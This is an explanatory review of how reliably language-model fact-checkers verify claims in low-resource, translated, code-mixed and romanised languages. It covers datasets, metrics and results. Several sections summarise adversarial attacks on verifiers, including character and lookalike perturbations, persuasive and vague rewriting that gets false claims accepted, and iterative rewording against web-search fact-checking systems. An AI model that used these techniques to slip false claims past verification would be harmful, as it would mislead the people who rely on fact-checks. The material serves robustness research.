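# Claims in low-resource, translated and mixed languages: how reliably language models verify them

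## How a language model checks a claim, and how the claim's language can change

Automated fact-checking uses software to judge whether a statement is true. The software is now often a large language model, a program that learns from a very large body of text how to continue text and respond to it. A verifier is any model or system that takes a claim, with or without evidence, and returns a verdict on its truth.

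Researchers have built and tested most verifiers in English, but claims that need checking appear in every language people type. Many of these are low-resource languages, meaning that the models' training data included little text in them. Hausa and Amharic are both low-resource, though each has tens of millions of speakers. A language shift happens when a verifier is given a claim in a language, or a mixture of languages, other than the English in which it was mainly tested.

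The verifier may then make more mistakes on ordinary claims, or it may become easier to fool with doctored claims and evidence. These two problems are easy to confuse, because a low score on doctored Romanian text can come from either.

### From a post to a verdict

CheckThat! is a yearly contest for fact-checking software, and its tasks follow the routine of professional fact-checkers. *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (Struß, Schellhammer and colleagues, 2026) lists the steps: deciding whether a claim is worth checking, looking for an earlier fact-check of it, gathering evidence, reaching a verdict and writing the article. Research on verifiers mostly covers the middle steps. *AfrIFact* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) reduces these to three: finding documents, extracting the sentences that bear on the claim, and labelling the claim.

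Suppose a post about old Calcutta ends by saying that the Howrah Bridge opened only in 1965. The bridge actually opened in 1943 and took its official name, Rabindra Setu, in 1965. The verifier first extracts the claim "The Howrah Bridge opened in 1965" from the post. *Generative Large Language Models in Automated Fact-Checking* (Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues, 2024), a review of 199 papers, describes models that do this by rewriting noisy posts as short, checkable sentences. The verifier then searches for evidence and might find the sentence "The bridge opened to traffic in February 1943." Finally, it compares the two sentences and labels the claim refuted.

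Each step can fail on its own. A search engine that does not recognize Rabindra Setu as another name for the Howrah Bridge may miss the best page, and the model then cannot use the evidence on that page, however well it evaluates evidence.

Closed-book verification skips the search, so the model gets only the claim and answers from what it learned in training. To judge the Howrah claim, it must have learned the year 1943, and the real link between the bridge and 1965 may well mislead it. Evidence-based verification gives the model the sentence about February 1943 and asks only whether that sentence supports or refutes the claim. A single line of instructions can determine which kind of check the model is asked to do. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026) prints two such prompts side by side, one asking for a check "strictly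 against the provided evidence" and the other for a check "using general knowledge".

Evidence can help a model much more with some sets of claims than with others. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models from 2024 and 2025 on the same English claims with and without evidence, allowing only "supports" or "refutes" as answers. On FEVEROUS, which contains claims about Wikipedia content, Qwen3-32B went from 64% correct without evidence to 82% with it. On HOVER, whose claims depend on facts scattered over several documents, it went from 64% to only 65%, probably because it had the right sentences but could not put them together. On Climate-FEVER, which contains claims about climate, it already scored 82% without evidence and reached 85% with it.

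The last pair of numbers shows that a model can do well on an evidence-based test while mostly answering from memory. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* also probed models' internal states and found that they leaned more towards stored knowledge on Climate-FEVER than on other test sets.

### The labels

Most evidence-based tests use three labels: supported, refuted, and not enough evidence. The third causes trouble because a careless judge may mark a claim as refuted when the evidence doesn't address it. *LLMpedia* (2026), which writes out a language model's knowledge as an encyclopedia and then checks it, restricts "refuted" to cases where the evidence contains a statement incompatible with the claim, such as a founding date of 1920 when the claim says 1850. Under this rule, a passage about the Howrah Bridge's length and steel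 leaves the 1965 claim at "not enough evidence", even if the claim is false.

*AVERITEC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) added a fourth label, conflicting evidence, to a set of 4,568 real claims from 50 fact-checking organisations. The label applies when sources disagree, for example when one archive dates the opening to 1943 and another to 1965. It also covers claims that are technically true but mislead by leaving out context. Journalists often meet such claims, and a true/false scheme has no label for them.

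### Accuracy, macro-F1 and AUROC

Accuracy is the share of claims that get the right label. It is misleading when most claims have the same label, as they usually do in real fact-checking data because journalists pick claims that look false. In the AVeriTeC test set, for example, 62% of claims are labelled refuted.

Take ten claims, eight refuted and two supported. One verifier answers "refuted" every time and gets eight right. Another gets six of the eight refuted claims right and both of the supported ones, which also makes eight. Both have 80% accuracy, though the first has done no checking at all. Macro-F1 separates them. For each label,

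F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses),

where a false alarm is a claim that wrongly gets the label and a miss is a claim that should have got it and did not. Macro-F1 is the plain average over labels, so rare labels count as much as common ones. The first verifier has an F1 of 16/18 = 0.89 on refuted claims and 0 on supported ones, for a macro-F1 of 0.44. The second has 12/14 = 0.86 and 4/6 = 0.67, for a macro-F1 of 0.76.

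The problem is just as bad in real test sets. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (Shah, 2026) used 190 English claims, 181 of them refuted, so a verifier that always answers "refuted" would get 95% right. *X-FACT* (Gupta and Srikumar, 2021) reports macro-F1 for a seven-label test, where always choosing the most common label scores 6.9 out of 100.

AUROC suits verifiers that return a score instead of a label, as closed-book methods often do. It is the chance that a random true claim scores higher than a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5. For example, if two true claims score 0.9 and 0.6 and two false ones score 0.7 and 0.2, three of the four true-false pairs are in the right order, and AUROC is 0.75. If every score above 0.5 counts as true, accuracy is also 75%. If all four scores are then halved, they all fall below 0.5 and the verifier labels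 every claim false. Accuracy drops to 50%, but AUROC stays at 0.75 because the order has not changed. A verifier that is merely less confident in Tamil than in English could show this pattern. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) treats closed-book checking as a separate task and compares methods for it on nine test sets, using a related measure, the area under the precision-recall curve.

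### Five ways a claim's language can change

"The claim was in Hindi" can describe several quite different situations. Here is the Howrah claim in five forms.

| Form | The claim |
|---|---|
| Written natively in Hindi | हावड़ा पुल तो 1965 में जाकर खुला था। |
| Translated from English for a test | हावड़ा ब्रिज 1965 में खुला। |
| Translated from Hindi into English before checking | The Howrah Bridge opened only in 1965. |
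| Code-mixed | Howrah Bridge ko public ke liye 1965 mein open kiya gaya tha. |
| Romanised Hindi | Howrah pul to 1965 mein jaakar khula tha. |

The native and test versions make the same factual claim, but the native one has small words that add a tone, roughly "not until as late as 1965". A translation of a neutral English sentence is unlikely to contain them. The bigger difference is in what people choose to make claims about, because a test set translated from English keeps the topics of its English source.

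Researchers translate anyway because it is cheap and gives them the same claims in every language. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Poly-FEVER*, translated their whole English set into ten other languages with Google's translation service for $2,644. They had rejected DeepL because it garbled verb tenses and word order. Chang, Kruengkrai and Yamagishi (2023), in *XFEVER*, used DeepL. They assume that facts are the same in any language, so a perfect translation keeps the verdict. Real translations contain errors, however. In *XFEVER*'s sample entry, the English evidence describes a man known for his vlogs, but the Japanese and Chinese versions both have "blog". This doesn't affect the verdict on the sample claim, that he is a content creator, but it might change the verdict on a claim that he makes videos.

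A working system might also translate in the other direction, into English before checking, so that the verifier can operate in its strongest language. This can lose information too. *Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Retrieval* (Pikuliak, Srba and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a post that reads, in English, "Educational institutions are reopening from January 18." The translation doesn't show which country the post is about, but the original was in Bengali, which points to Bangladesh.

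Code-mixed text combines words or grammar from two or more languages, and Hindi mixed with English is called Hinglish. A foreign name alone does not make a sentence code-mixed. *Challenges and Limitations with the Metrics Measuring the Complexity of Code-Mixed Text* (2021) classes an English sentence about the cricketers Tendulkar and Kohli as plain English. Natural Hinglish can be heavily mixed. Thakur, Sharma and Chopra (2025), in *HiFACTMix*, collected claims by Indian chief ministers in which 55% of the words and word pieces are English.

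When researchers cannot find natural mixed text, they make it. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026) keeps the Hindi grammar and function words and swaps a set fraction of the content words for English ones from a bilingual dictionary. This can introduce errors that a bilingual writer would avoid. In the Howrah claim, "khula tha" means "opened". Replacing only "khula" with "open" gives "open tha", which reads as "was open". The bridge was open in 1965, so the claim is now true but still labelled false.

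Romanised text is typed in Latin letters, although its language normally uses another script. The code-mixed line in the table is also romanised, but text can have one property without the other. People type pure Hindi in Latin letters, and they also insert English words in Latin script into text written in Devanagari, the usual script of Hindi. Romanised Hindi has no fixed spelling. For example, the word for "in" is spelled "mein" in the table and "me" in the examples of *Challenges and Limitations with the Metrics Measuring the Complexity of Code-Mixed Text*.

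### Language gap and attack drop

Let A be a verifier's score on some test, in percentage points. The language gap for a language L compares that language with English on unmanipulated claims:

language gap(L) = A(English) − A(L).

An attack is a deliberate manipulation of the claim or its evidence, such as a misspelling or a swapped name. The attack drop compares clean and manipulated inputs within one language:

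attack drop(L) = A(L, clean) − A(L, attacked).

Language shift *reopens* a weakness only if the attack drop is larger in the other language than in English. This can happen even when the language gap is small, and a large gap doesn't guarantee it, as these invented scores show.

| | Clean | Attacked | Language gap | Attack drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 85 | 65 | – | 20 |
| Language P | 60 | 40 | 25 | 20 |
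| Language Q | 80 | 45 | 5 | 35 |

On clean claims, the verifier is much worse in P than in English, but the attack lowers its score by the same 20 points in both. In Q, it is nearly as good as in English on clean claims, but the attack does more harm than it does in English. A test on clean claims alone would miss this weakness in Q and show a problem only in P.

The attack drop in L minus the attack drop in English equals the language gap on attacked inputs minus the language gap on clean ones. For Q, the drops give 35 − 20 = 15 and the gaps give 20 − 5 = 15. So a weakness reopens exactly when the attack widens the language gap, and a study needs clean and attacked scores in both languages to detect this. Attacked scores alone would show a 20-point difference between English and Q, but not how much of it the attack caused.

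Low starting scores complicate the comparison because a verifier cannot lose more points than it has. In Shah's test, Llama 3.1 8B began at 17.89% on Romanian claims with clean evidence, so a small drop from there does little to show that the model is robust. Comparing drops as ratios can also give the opposite result from comparing them in points. In the table, P loses a third of its clean score and English loses under a quarter. The definition counts points, so P has not reopened anything, but readers should check which measure a study uses. With 190 claims per language, chance alone can shift the difference between two attack drops by about ten points.

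### The main multilingual datasets

Much of the evidence on language shift comes from seven datasets, six of which are mentioned above. The seventh is *EuroVerdict* (Russo, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025), for which professional fact-checkers chose claims in their own languages and wrote a short explanation of what is wrong with each. Shah's claims come from this dataset.

| Dataset | Built by | Languages | Size | Task | Native or translated |
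|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-Fact | Gupta and Srikumar | 25, no English | 31,189 claims | Verdict, seven labels | Native |
| XFEVER | Chang and colleagues | English and 5 others | 11,710 test pairs per language | Verdict from given evidence, three labels | Machine-translated; 600 test pairs also by professionals |
| MultiClaim | Pikuliak and colleagues | 27 (posts), 39 (fact-checks) | 28,092 posts, 205,751 fact-checks | Find the existing fact-check for a post | Native, with a machine-translated English copy |
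| Poly-FEVER | Zhang and colleagues | English and 10 others | 77,973 claims, each in all 11 | Verdict, true or false | Machine-translated |
| EuroVerdict | Russo and colleagues | 8 European, with English | 1,642 claims | Write an explained verdict | Native |
| AfrIFact | Azime and colleagues | 10 African and English | 18,256 claims | Retrieve, extract evidence, verdict with three labels | Health claims human-translated; culture and news claims native |
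| HiFACT | Thakur and colleagues | Hinglish | 1,500 claims | Verdict with evidence, four labels | Native |

Scores from different rows cannot be compared directly, because random guessing gets 50% on Poly-FEVER's two labels but about 14% on X-Fact's seven. Thakur and colleagues call HiFACT's fourth label "Unverified" when they describe the data and "Partially False" when they describe their classifier. MultiClaim, which tests search rather than verdicts, is easy to confuse with two other datasets that have similar names. *Multilingual vs Crosslingual Retrieval of Fact-Checked Claims* (2025) draws 47 languages from a second version of MultiClaim, and *MultiClaimNet* (2025) is a separate collection of grouped claims whose largest part covers 78 languages.

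Only some of the datasets can be used to measure a language gap, because that requires comparable claims in English and in the other language. XFEVER, Poly-FEVER and the health half of AfrIFact use translation to provide the same claims in every language. XFEVER's five languages besides English are Spanish, French, Indonesian, Japanese and Chinese, so it is of little use for studying low-resource languages. X-Fact and HiFACT contain claims that people actually made, but no English claims to compare them with. EuroVerdict has native claims in English and seven other languages, but the claims differ from one language to another. In Shah's samples of 190 claims each, 181 of the English claims are refuted, compared with 109 of the German ones, so a difference in score between those two samples is partly due to differences in the claims themselves.

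None of the seven datasets includes adversarially altered copies of its claims. To measure how much attacks lower a model's performance, researchers have to build the attacks themselves. Shah did this by deleting, replacing and rewriting evidence for claims in four of EuroVerdict's languages.

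## What English-language tests show about attacks on verifiers

The drop in performance that attacks cause in English is the baseline for every other language. Most English experiments use FEVER, a set of 185,000 short claims with evidence from Wikipedia. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking*, Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues (2025) surveyed 38 attacks on claims. Of these, 22 edit characters or words and 16 produce whole new sentences. They note that researchers share no standard for which models to attack, how to score the result or how much of a claim an attack may change. This is partly why the English studies seem to contradict each other.

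### The classic perturbations

| Change | The Howrah claim afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | The Howrah Bridge opened in 1965. |
| Characters | The Howrah Brigde opened in 1965. |
| Synonym | The Howrah Bridge debuted in 1965. |
| Word order | The Bridge Howrah opened in 1965. |
| Paraphrase | It was in 1965 that the Howrah Bridge opened. |
| Entity swap | Rabindra Setu opened in 1965. |

Every version is still false, and a sentence dating the opening to 1943 still refutes it, so the verdict should stay the same. The entity swap mainly makes evidence harder to find. Casual wording can also make evidence harder to find. Liu and colleagues cite a test in which a Wikipedia search tool's recall fell from 90% on FEVER claims to 72% on the same claims in conversational English.

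Such edits made fine-tuned verifiers much less accurate. Mamta and Cocarascu (2025), in *FACTEVAL*, applied 16 kinds of perturbation to FEVER claims without changing the evidence. BERT, an early language model they fine-tuned on FEVER, classified 94% of the unaltered claims correctly. Its accuracy fell to 81% after synonym changes, 73% after word shuffling and 72% after letter swaps.

The usual explanation is that these models rely on surface cues. During fine-tuning, a model can learn which wordings tend to go with which label, and that may be enough to score well without comparing the claim with the evidence. Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, found signs of this on ClimateCheck, a set of social-media claims about climate. Models trained on the claims alone beat prompted Llama models and the winner of a 2025 fact-checking contest,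 which were all given evidence.

In *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*, Aarnes and Setty (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model, on ordinary claims containing numbers, with the correct evidence supplied. The model then recognised 95.8% of true claims, and the same share when the researchers reworded the numbers without changing their meaning. When they altered the claims to make them false, it labelled only 8.7% correctly. The model had learned what true claims look like, and it kept labelling claims true when the number no longer matched the evidence.

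### Persuasive rewriting

Typos and synonyms don't change a claim's tone, but real disinformation often flatters its readers, appeals to popularity or stays vague. In *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems*, Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite claims with 23 persuasion techniques, such as slogans and appeals to patriotism, while keeping the facts the same. They discarded eight techniques because too many of the rewrites no longer fit the original label.

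The claims came from FEVER and from FEVEROUS, whose claims are longer and whose evidence includes tables. The verifiers had to answer true or false. The researchers fine-tuned three models (RoBERTa, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B) and also tested Llama-3-8B with prompting alone. The table gives accuracy for the two Llama verifiers with gold evidence, the passages that human annotators chose as settling the claim. In the "random" row, the attacker picks a technique at random. In the "worst of 15" row, the attacker tries every remaining technique on the verifier and keeps the most damaging rewrite.

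| | FEVER, fine-tuned | FEVER, prompted | FEVEROUS, fine-tuned | FEVEROUS, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean claims | 90.3% | 89.3% | 85.0% | 78.2% |
| Synonyms, characters, word swaps, paraphrase | 81.5–86.7% | 81–86% | 82.1–84.2% | 74–77% |
| Persuasion, random | 76.1% | 77.1% | 76.5% | 69.1% |
| Persuasion, worst of 15 | 12.7% | 15.3% | 35.4% | 14.6% |

On FEVER, the small edits lowered the prompted model's score by 3 to 8 points, and a random persuasive rewrite lowered it by 12. The fine-tuned model's score fell by similar amounts.

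The four edits in this study were mild. They touched about a tenth of the words, and in a short claim the word swap exchanged only one pair. RoBERTa, a much smaller model from 2019, did just as well as the large language models under these edits. It started at 94.3% on FEVER and kept between 84.5% and 92.9%. The results are therefore not evidence that large language models have fixed the old vulnerability to small edits.

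Persuasive rewriting mostly made the verifier reject true claims. Among FEVER claims that RoBERTa had judged correctly before, rewriting with a randomly chosen persuasion technique made it accept only 7% of the false ones but reject 39% of the true ones, even with gold evidence. Someone trying to spread a falsehood would gain little from most of the techniques, and attacks on a person's reputation almost never worked. Vagueness was the exception, getting 38% of false FEVER claims accepted. In one FEVEROUS example, a claim that a bird's eggs take 50 days to hatch was changed to "approximately one and a half months", and the verifier accepted it although the evidence gave about 30 days.

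Part of the near-total collapse in the worst-of-15 figures may come from faulty rewrites rather than verifier errors. An annotator checked 30 rewrites per technique and found that, even among the techniques that were kept, about 10% of rewrites no longer matched the original label, mostly because they had become too vague to check. If these faults are independent, about 79% of claims have at least one faulty rewrite among the 15, so an attacker who can try them all will often find one. The figures for random rewrites are more reliable, since a 10% fault rate cannot explain the rejection of 39% of true claims.

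*AtomEval* (Cen, 2026) examined whether attacks on a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B verifier changed the claims they rewrote, using 400 false FEVER claims. One claim wrongly dated a film to 2010, and a rewrite changed the date to 2007, which is correct. The usual scoring counts the attack as a success if the verifier accepts the new date, even though the verifier is right. When Cen removed rewrites that had changed the claim, the success rate fell from 45.9% to 23.2% for one combination of attack and rewriting model, but only from 55.5% to 52.0% for another, so no single correction fits every published success rate.

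### Why FactEval found prompted models fragile

Mamta and Cocarascu also tested prompted models and concluded that they are brittle. Llama 3 8B scored 57% on clean claims, 47% with synonyms, 39% with swapped letters and 36% with shuffled words. Guessing among the three labels would give 33%. The experiment differs in several ways from the persuasion study, which may explain why these results seem to conflict with the 81–86% reported there.

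The biggest difference is that FactEval used the base version of Llama 3, which was trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. It was a poor verifier even without attacks. Mistral 7B, which was instruction-tuned, scored 73% in the same test before the attacks. Synonyms lowered its score by 3 points, and single-letter changes lowered it by 4 to 7 points. The prompted Llama in the persuasion study lost a similar amount.

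FactEval's edits were also heavier. Shuffling the words lowered Mistral's score by 12 points. In the harshest test, which replaced half the characters with similar-looking digits and symbols, Mistral fell to 47% and BERT to 49%. Some edits changed the facts stated in a claim. In one printed example, swapping characters changed the year in a true claim from 1997 to 1979. Llama answered "refuted", which is right for the new claim, but FactEval counted it as a failure.

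In FactEval, models can answer "not enough evidence", and they often did when attacked. The paper prints four supported or refuted claims disguised with lookalike characters, each with the verdicts of three models, and ten of the twelve verdicts are "not enough evidence". That answer is wrong, but less dangerous than calling a false claim true. The persuasion study did not offer this option. FactEval's "attack success rate" mostly matches the drop in score as a share of the clean score, so a 10-point drop from 57% appears as about 17%.

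One pattern in FactEval's results suggests that something besides the named perturbations lowered the scores. The base Llama model lost 9.9 points when "do not" was changed to "don't", 10.1 when the change was reversed, and 10.2 when numbers were written as words. Many short claims contain nothing for these edits to change, so the edits can hardly explain such similar losses. Some of the printed examples have lost their capital letters or gained stray spaces, so a formatting change across all the altered test sets may be the real cause. The same model lost 10.6 points when words were replaced with synonyms, only 0.7 more than when "do not" was changed to "don't".

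Better prompting did not reliably protect against attacks. Asking Mistral to think step by step raised its score on unaltered claims from 73% to 81%, but swapping in synonyms then lowered the score by 6 points instead of 3. Adding worked examples to the prompt raised the score on unaltered claims to 84% but doubled the drop caused by word shuffling, to 24 points.

### Newer models and live search

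GPT-5.4 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash are the newest models in these verification tests. Aarnes and Setty prompted both with true numerical claims and correct evidence. Rewording a number without changing its meaning moved their accuracy by at most about 4 points, and sometimes raised it. When the researchers substituted a different value, the two models correctly answered "false" 86% to 93% of the time, compared with 70% to 87% for prompted Qwen3-8B.

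Negation was much harder. On claims whose quantity the researchers had negated, GPT-5.4 Pro was right 39% of the time and Gemini 54%, where chance would give 50%. There were only 52 such claims, so these figures are rough. Both models scored 20% or less when symbols hid the number, but that result is less worrying because the test labels those claims false, when they are arguably neither true nor false.

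Training can fix failures like these, but the fix can be limited to the kind of change the model was trained on. After fine-tuning on altered claims, Qwen3-8B got 97.7% of them right. When the number was changed in the evidence instead, it scored 78%, down from 91% before fine-tuning. For instance, it accepted $24.9 million as support for "more than $25 million". After training on both kinds of change, it scored 98% on each.

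Tests outside fact-checking also suggest that small edits still affect strong models a little. *Brittlebench* (2026), which covers general benchmarks, reports that typos and spacing changes lower even the largest models' scores by several points, and that Claude Opus 4.5's score fell about as much as those of open models. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) used paraphrased questions. Stronger models generally made fewer errors on a single paraphrase, but they still failed some questions when scored on the worst of five paraphrases.

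In most of these verification tests, the model is given the right evidence, but a working system has to search for it. Usmanova and colleagues found that replacing retrieved evidence with gold evidence raised accuracy by 14 to 22 points. Attacks can also make the search worse. In the persuasion study, a random rewrite lowered the share of relevant pages among a keyword search's top five results by 17 points on FEVER and 16 on FEVEROUS. With a search method that compares meanings, the share fell by 8 and 12 points.

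Ou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DECEIVE-AFC*, attacked three complete systems that use language models and search the web. Four of FactEval's perturbations, including letter swaps and lookalike characters, succeeded only 4% to 12% of the time. The researchers left out one system's result for claims with digits in place of letters because it refused to judge so many of them, and they note that people would also struggle to read such claims. In a more successful attack, a language model repeatedly reworded each claim using feedback from a stand-in fact-checker, while other checks guarded against changes of meaning. This attack succeeded 19% to 31% of the time and cut the most accurate system's accuracy from 78.7% to 53.7%.

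### Which weaknesses are closed

Light typos, synonyms and paraphrases are now a minor problem, though not a solved one, for instruction-tuned models that have the right evidence. The same edits remain a serious problem for BERT in FactEval, and possibly for base models, whose losses there are hard to interpret. Disguising characters heavily enough to make the text hard for people to read still defeats the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models.

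Changes that affect how a claim relates to its evidence are a bigger concern. Leite and colleagues found that vague wording gets false claims past verifiers even with gold evidence, though they tested only models of up to 8 billion parameters. GPT-5.4 Pro still makes errors on negated quantities. Repeated rewording is effective against complete systems with web search, where it can disrupt both the search and the reasoning.

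In English, light edits cause a prompted 8-billion-parameter model with gold evidence to lose 3 to 8 points, which is the most useful figure for comparison with other languages. A larger loss in another language would suggest that the model is more vulnerable to light edits in that language, but only if the edits are equally light. Matching them is hard because changing one letter can alter a word more in one language than in another.

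## First view: verifiers are weaker in languages they saw little of

Researchers offer three main explanations for why verdicts get worse outside English. The simplest is that models read many languages poorly because they learned them from very little text. The second is how particular models were trained, and the third is missing evidence and uneven tests. Later sections cover both.

Checking a claim takes careful reading because the verdict often depends on a negation, a tense, or the difference between "nearly" and "more than". Someone with weak Hindi could see that the Howrah claim is about a bridge and a year but miss the words that turn "in 1965" into "not until 1965". GPT-5.4 Pro gets most negated quantities wrong even in English, so models should do even worse in languages that made up little of their training data.

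Language models have very little text to learn from in some languages. Azime and colleagues list how much text each of the ten African languages they study has in MADLAD, a large collection of web pages. Swahili has about 2,400 megabytes, while Wolof, which has some five million speakers, has 5 megabytes, or roughly ten novels' worth. Verifiers may therefore be worst for the people who need them most, since Wolof speakers also have fewer published fact-checks to turn to.

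If this view is right, models should score lower on the same claims in languages with less training text. This should hold even when they are given the evidence, because they would have trouble reading it.

### A small model ahead of three large ones

In *When Scale Meets Diversity*, Shcharbakova, Anikina and colleagues (2025) tested five models on X-Fact, the set of real claims in 25 languages with seven labels. They fine-tuned two small models, XLM-R (270 million parameters) and mT5 (580 million), on X-Fact's 19,079 training claims, which cover 13 of the languages. The three larger models were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral Nemo 12B, all from 2024. The researchers either prompted these with seven worked examples or fine-tuned them with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged.

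The table shows macro-F1 scores out of 100. Always choosing the most common label scores about 7. The last row shows the best result any large model reached on each test set, with or without evidence.

| | Same languages and websites as in training | Same languages, new websites | New languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT, the 2021 baseline | 41.9 | 16.2 | 16.7 |
| XLM-R | 57.7 | 47.6 | 43.2 |
| XLM-R, only the output layer trained | 51.4 | 40.8 | 41.3 |
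| mT5 | 47.6 | 22.2 | 19.2 |
| Best large model | 16.9 | 16.1 | 15.4 |

XLM-R was pretrained on text in 100 languages, while Llama 3.1 officially supports eight. That fits the first view, but broad coverage is not enough, since mT5 was pretrained on 101 languages and still scored only 19.2 on the new ones.

Fine-tuning on thousands of labelled claims also teaches a model how fact-checkers use the labels. The line between "mostly false" and "partly true" depends partly on house style, and seven examples can't convey much of it. XLM-R lost 10 points when the claims came from unfamiliar websites in familiar languages, and only about 4 more when the languages were new too. This suggests some of its lead comes from learning how particular websites use the labels. XLM-R with only its output layer trained scored surprisingly high, almost 10 points above a fully trained mBERT, and that result deserves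 a replication.

X-Fact has no English claims, so the scores of 57.7 and 16.9 only compare kinds of model and ways of training them. They do show that the large models' low scores are not simply due to claims that are impossible to verify, since a much smaller model did far better on the same claims. Small fine-tuned models are also used in practice. *Multilingual Fact-Checking at Scale* (Amatya and Setty, 2026) describes a system at the company Factiverse that uses them for every step, from spotting claims to judging them.

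Shcharbakova and colleagues also concluded that the large models struggle to use evidence, but evidence raised macro-F1 in 13 of 18 comparisons across three models, two methods and three test sets. Most of the exceptions involve fine-tuned Llama. The gains were often bigger than the losses, with prompted Mistral Nemo rising from 8.5 to 14.8. The large models' best score, however, came from Qwen without evidence (16.9, against 15.9 with it).

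### Indonesian and Polish ahead of German and Spanish

Shcharbakova, Anikina and colleagues also broke down the large models' results by language. In *Cross-Lingual Fact Verification* (2025), they gave each model the claim and its evidence, with instructions in English, and asked for one of the seven labels in English. In a study of 47 languages, Qazi (2025) instead translated the prompts into the claim's language.

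After fine-tuning, Mistral Nemo gave no valid label for 20% of claims, Llama for about 6%, and Qwen for well under 1%. Most of these failures were replies in the language of the claim, including 325 Bengali answers from Mistral Nemo. Llama also returned 111 empty replies to Bengali claims. The failures were concentrated in languages with non-Latin scripts, including Georgian, Tamil, Arabic and Punjabi. A correct verdict written in Bengali would count as a failure here, so the failures are weak evidence of whether a model understood the claim.

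Scores were low even in the best languages, and they didn't follow the amount of text available. Fine-tuned Qwen reached a macro-F1 of about 31 in both Polish and Indonesian. German ranged from about 12 to 25 across models and methods, and Spanish was similar. The highest score was 34, in Norwegian, which was missing from the fine-tuning data. Arabic scores stayed below 13, although the researchers class Arabic, like German and Spanish, as well represented.

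The amount of training text alone doesn't easily explain this result. Far more text exists in German and Spanish than in Polish or Indonesian, so German and Spanish should rank higher. Shcharbakova and colleagues suggest that official support matters more than the amount of text, since Qwen's developers list Polish and Indonesian among its languages. But their own list of the languages each model supports includes German and Spanish for all three models, and it doesn't include Norwegian. Qwen also supports Arabic and Bengali, which both scored below 13.

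Differences between the sets of claims seem a more likely explanation. The Polish claims in X-Fact come from different websites than the German ones and are not translations of them. The topics and the mix of labels also differ, and some languages have no claims under some of the seven labels. The Norwegian set may simply have been easier.

The finding on scripts has the same problem. Latin-script languages had the highest median scores for Llama and Qwen, but the Devanagari group contains only Hindi and Marathi, and the Arabic-script group only Arabic and Persian. Shcharbakova and colleagues suggest that tokenisation, the step that cuts text into pieces before the model processes it, is another possible cause. Text in scripts that are rare in training data tends to be cut into many tiny pieces, which could make it harder to read however well the model knows the language. Their experiment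 can't separate the effect of tokenisation from the effect of knowing a language less well.

The X-Fact ranking suggests that more text does not automatically mean better verdicts, but it is a poor test of the first view. A better test would use the same claims in every language.

### How AfrIFact was built

AfrIFact, which Azime and colleagues released in April 2026, provides this for one of its halves. It covers English, Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Oromo, Shona, Swahili, Twi, Wolof, Yoruba and isiZulu.

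The health half uses 93 English articles from the World Health Organization's website. Human translators had already translated them into five of the African languages for an earlier project, and the team commissioned translations into the other five. GPT-4.1 wrote questions to guide annotators to each article's important points. The annotators then wrote nine English claims per article: three that the article supports, three that it refutes and three that it leaves open. This gave 848 claims, which native speakers translated into all ten languages. An automatic quality score flagged weak translations for review. The team carried over the labels and evidence sentences from the English originals.

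For the culture and news half, annotators worked in each language from the start. They read Wikipedia articles on local leaders, food, religion and sport, supplemented with regional news, and wrote around 810 claims per language based on them.

### Searching in African languages

The team first tested search, using models that turn the claim and each document into lists of numbers and rank the documents by how similar their lists are to the claim's. The score, nDCG@10, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the right documents appear nearer the top of the first ten results.

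When systems only had to find articles in the same language as a health claim, the best model scored 0.63 in English and 0.42 on average in the African languages. When the pool held the articles in all 11 languages and every translation of the right article counted as correct, the best system scored 0.30 for English claims and 0.22 for claims in African languages. The drop matters because the page that refutes a Twi claim may exist only in English.

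A second test gave the system the right document and asked it to pick out the sentences that settle the claim. On health claims, the best score was 0.79 in English, and the best average across the African languages was 0.41. In the culture and news half, the corresponding scores were 0.76 and 0.54, though Shona reached 0.80, above English.

The team also tried BM25, a keyword method that scores sentences by the words they share with the claim, and its results count against the first view. BM25 isn't trained on any language, so a shortage of training text can't explain why it scored 0.78 in English and 0.38 in the African languages on health claims, a gap as wide as the neural models'. The gap probably comes from how the test was made. Annotators wrote the English claims while looking at the English article, so they probably reused its words. Translators then handled claims and articles separately,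 and may well have chosen different words for the same thing. Exact matches are rarer still in languages such as isiZulu, which pack much of the grammar into long words with many forms. At least some of the search gap is therefore not caused by what models have learned.

### Verdicts in African languages

For the verdicts, every model received the claim and the whole document, and in one condition also the key sentences that annotators had marked. With three labels, guessing gives 33% accuracy. The table shows accuracy on the health half with the key sentences marked, with and without three worked examples in the prompt. The open models' scores without examples are averages over three prompts.

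| | English, no examples | African average, no examples | English, three examples | African average, three examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AfriqueQwen-14B | 33% | 34% | 92% | 77% |
| Qwen-3-14B | 35% | 35% | 74% | 47% |
| Command R | 64% | 39% | 90% | 46% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 58% | 49% | 71% | 52% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 84% | 58% | 89% | 59% |
| Llama-3-70B | 79% | 58% | 90% | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 83% | 79% | 84% | 78% |

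Without examples, most open models of 14 billion parameters or fewer were at or near chance in the African languages. Gemma-3-27B did better, at 58%, or 61% with no sentences marked. GPT-5.2 did much better than all of them. Given only the document, it averaged 83% across the African languages and scored 88% in English.

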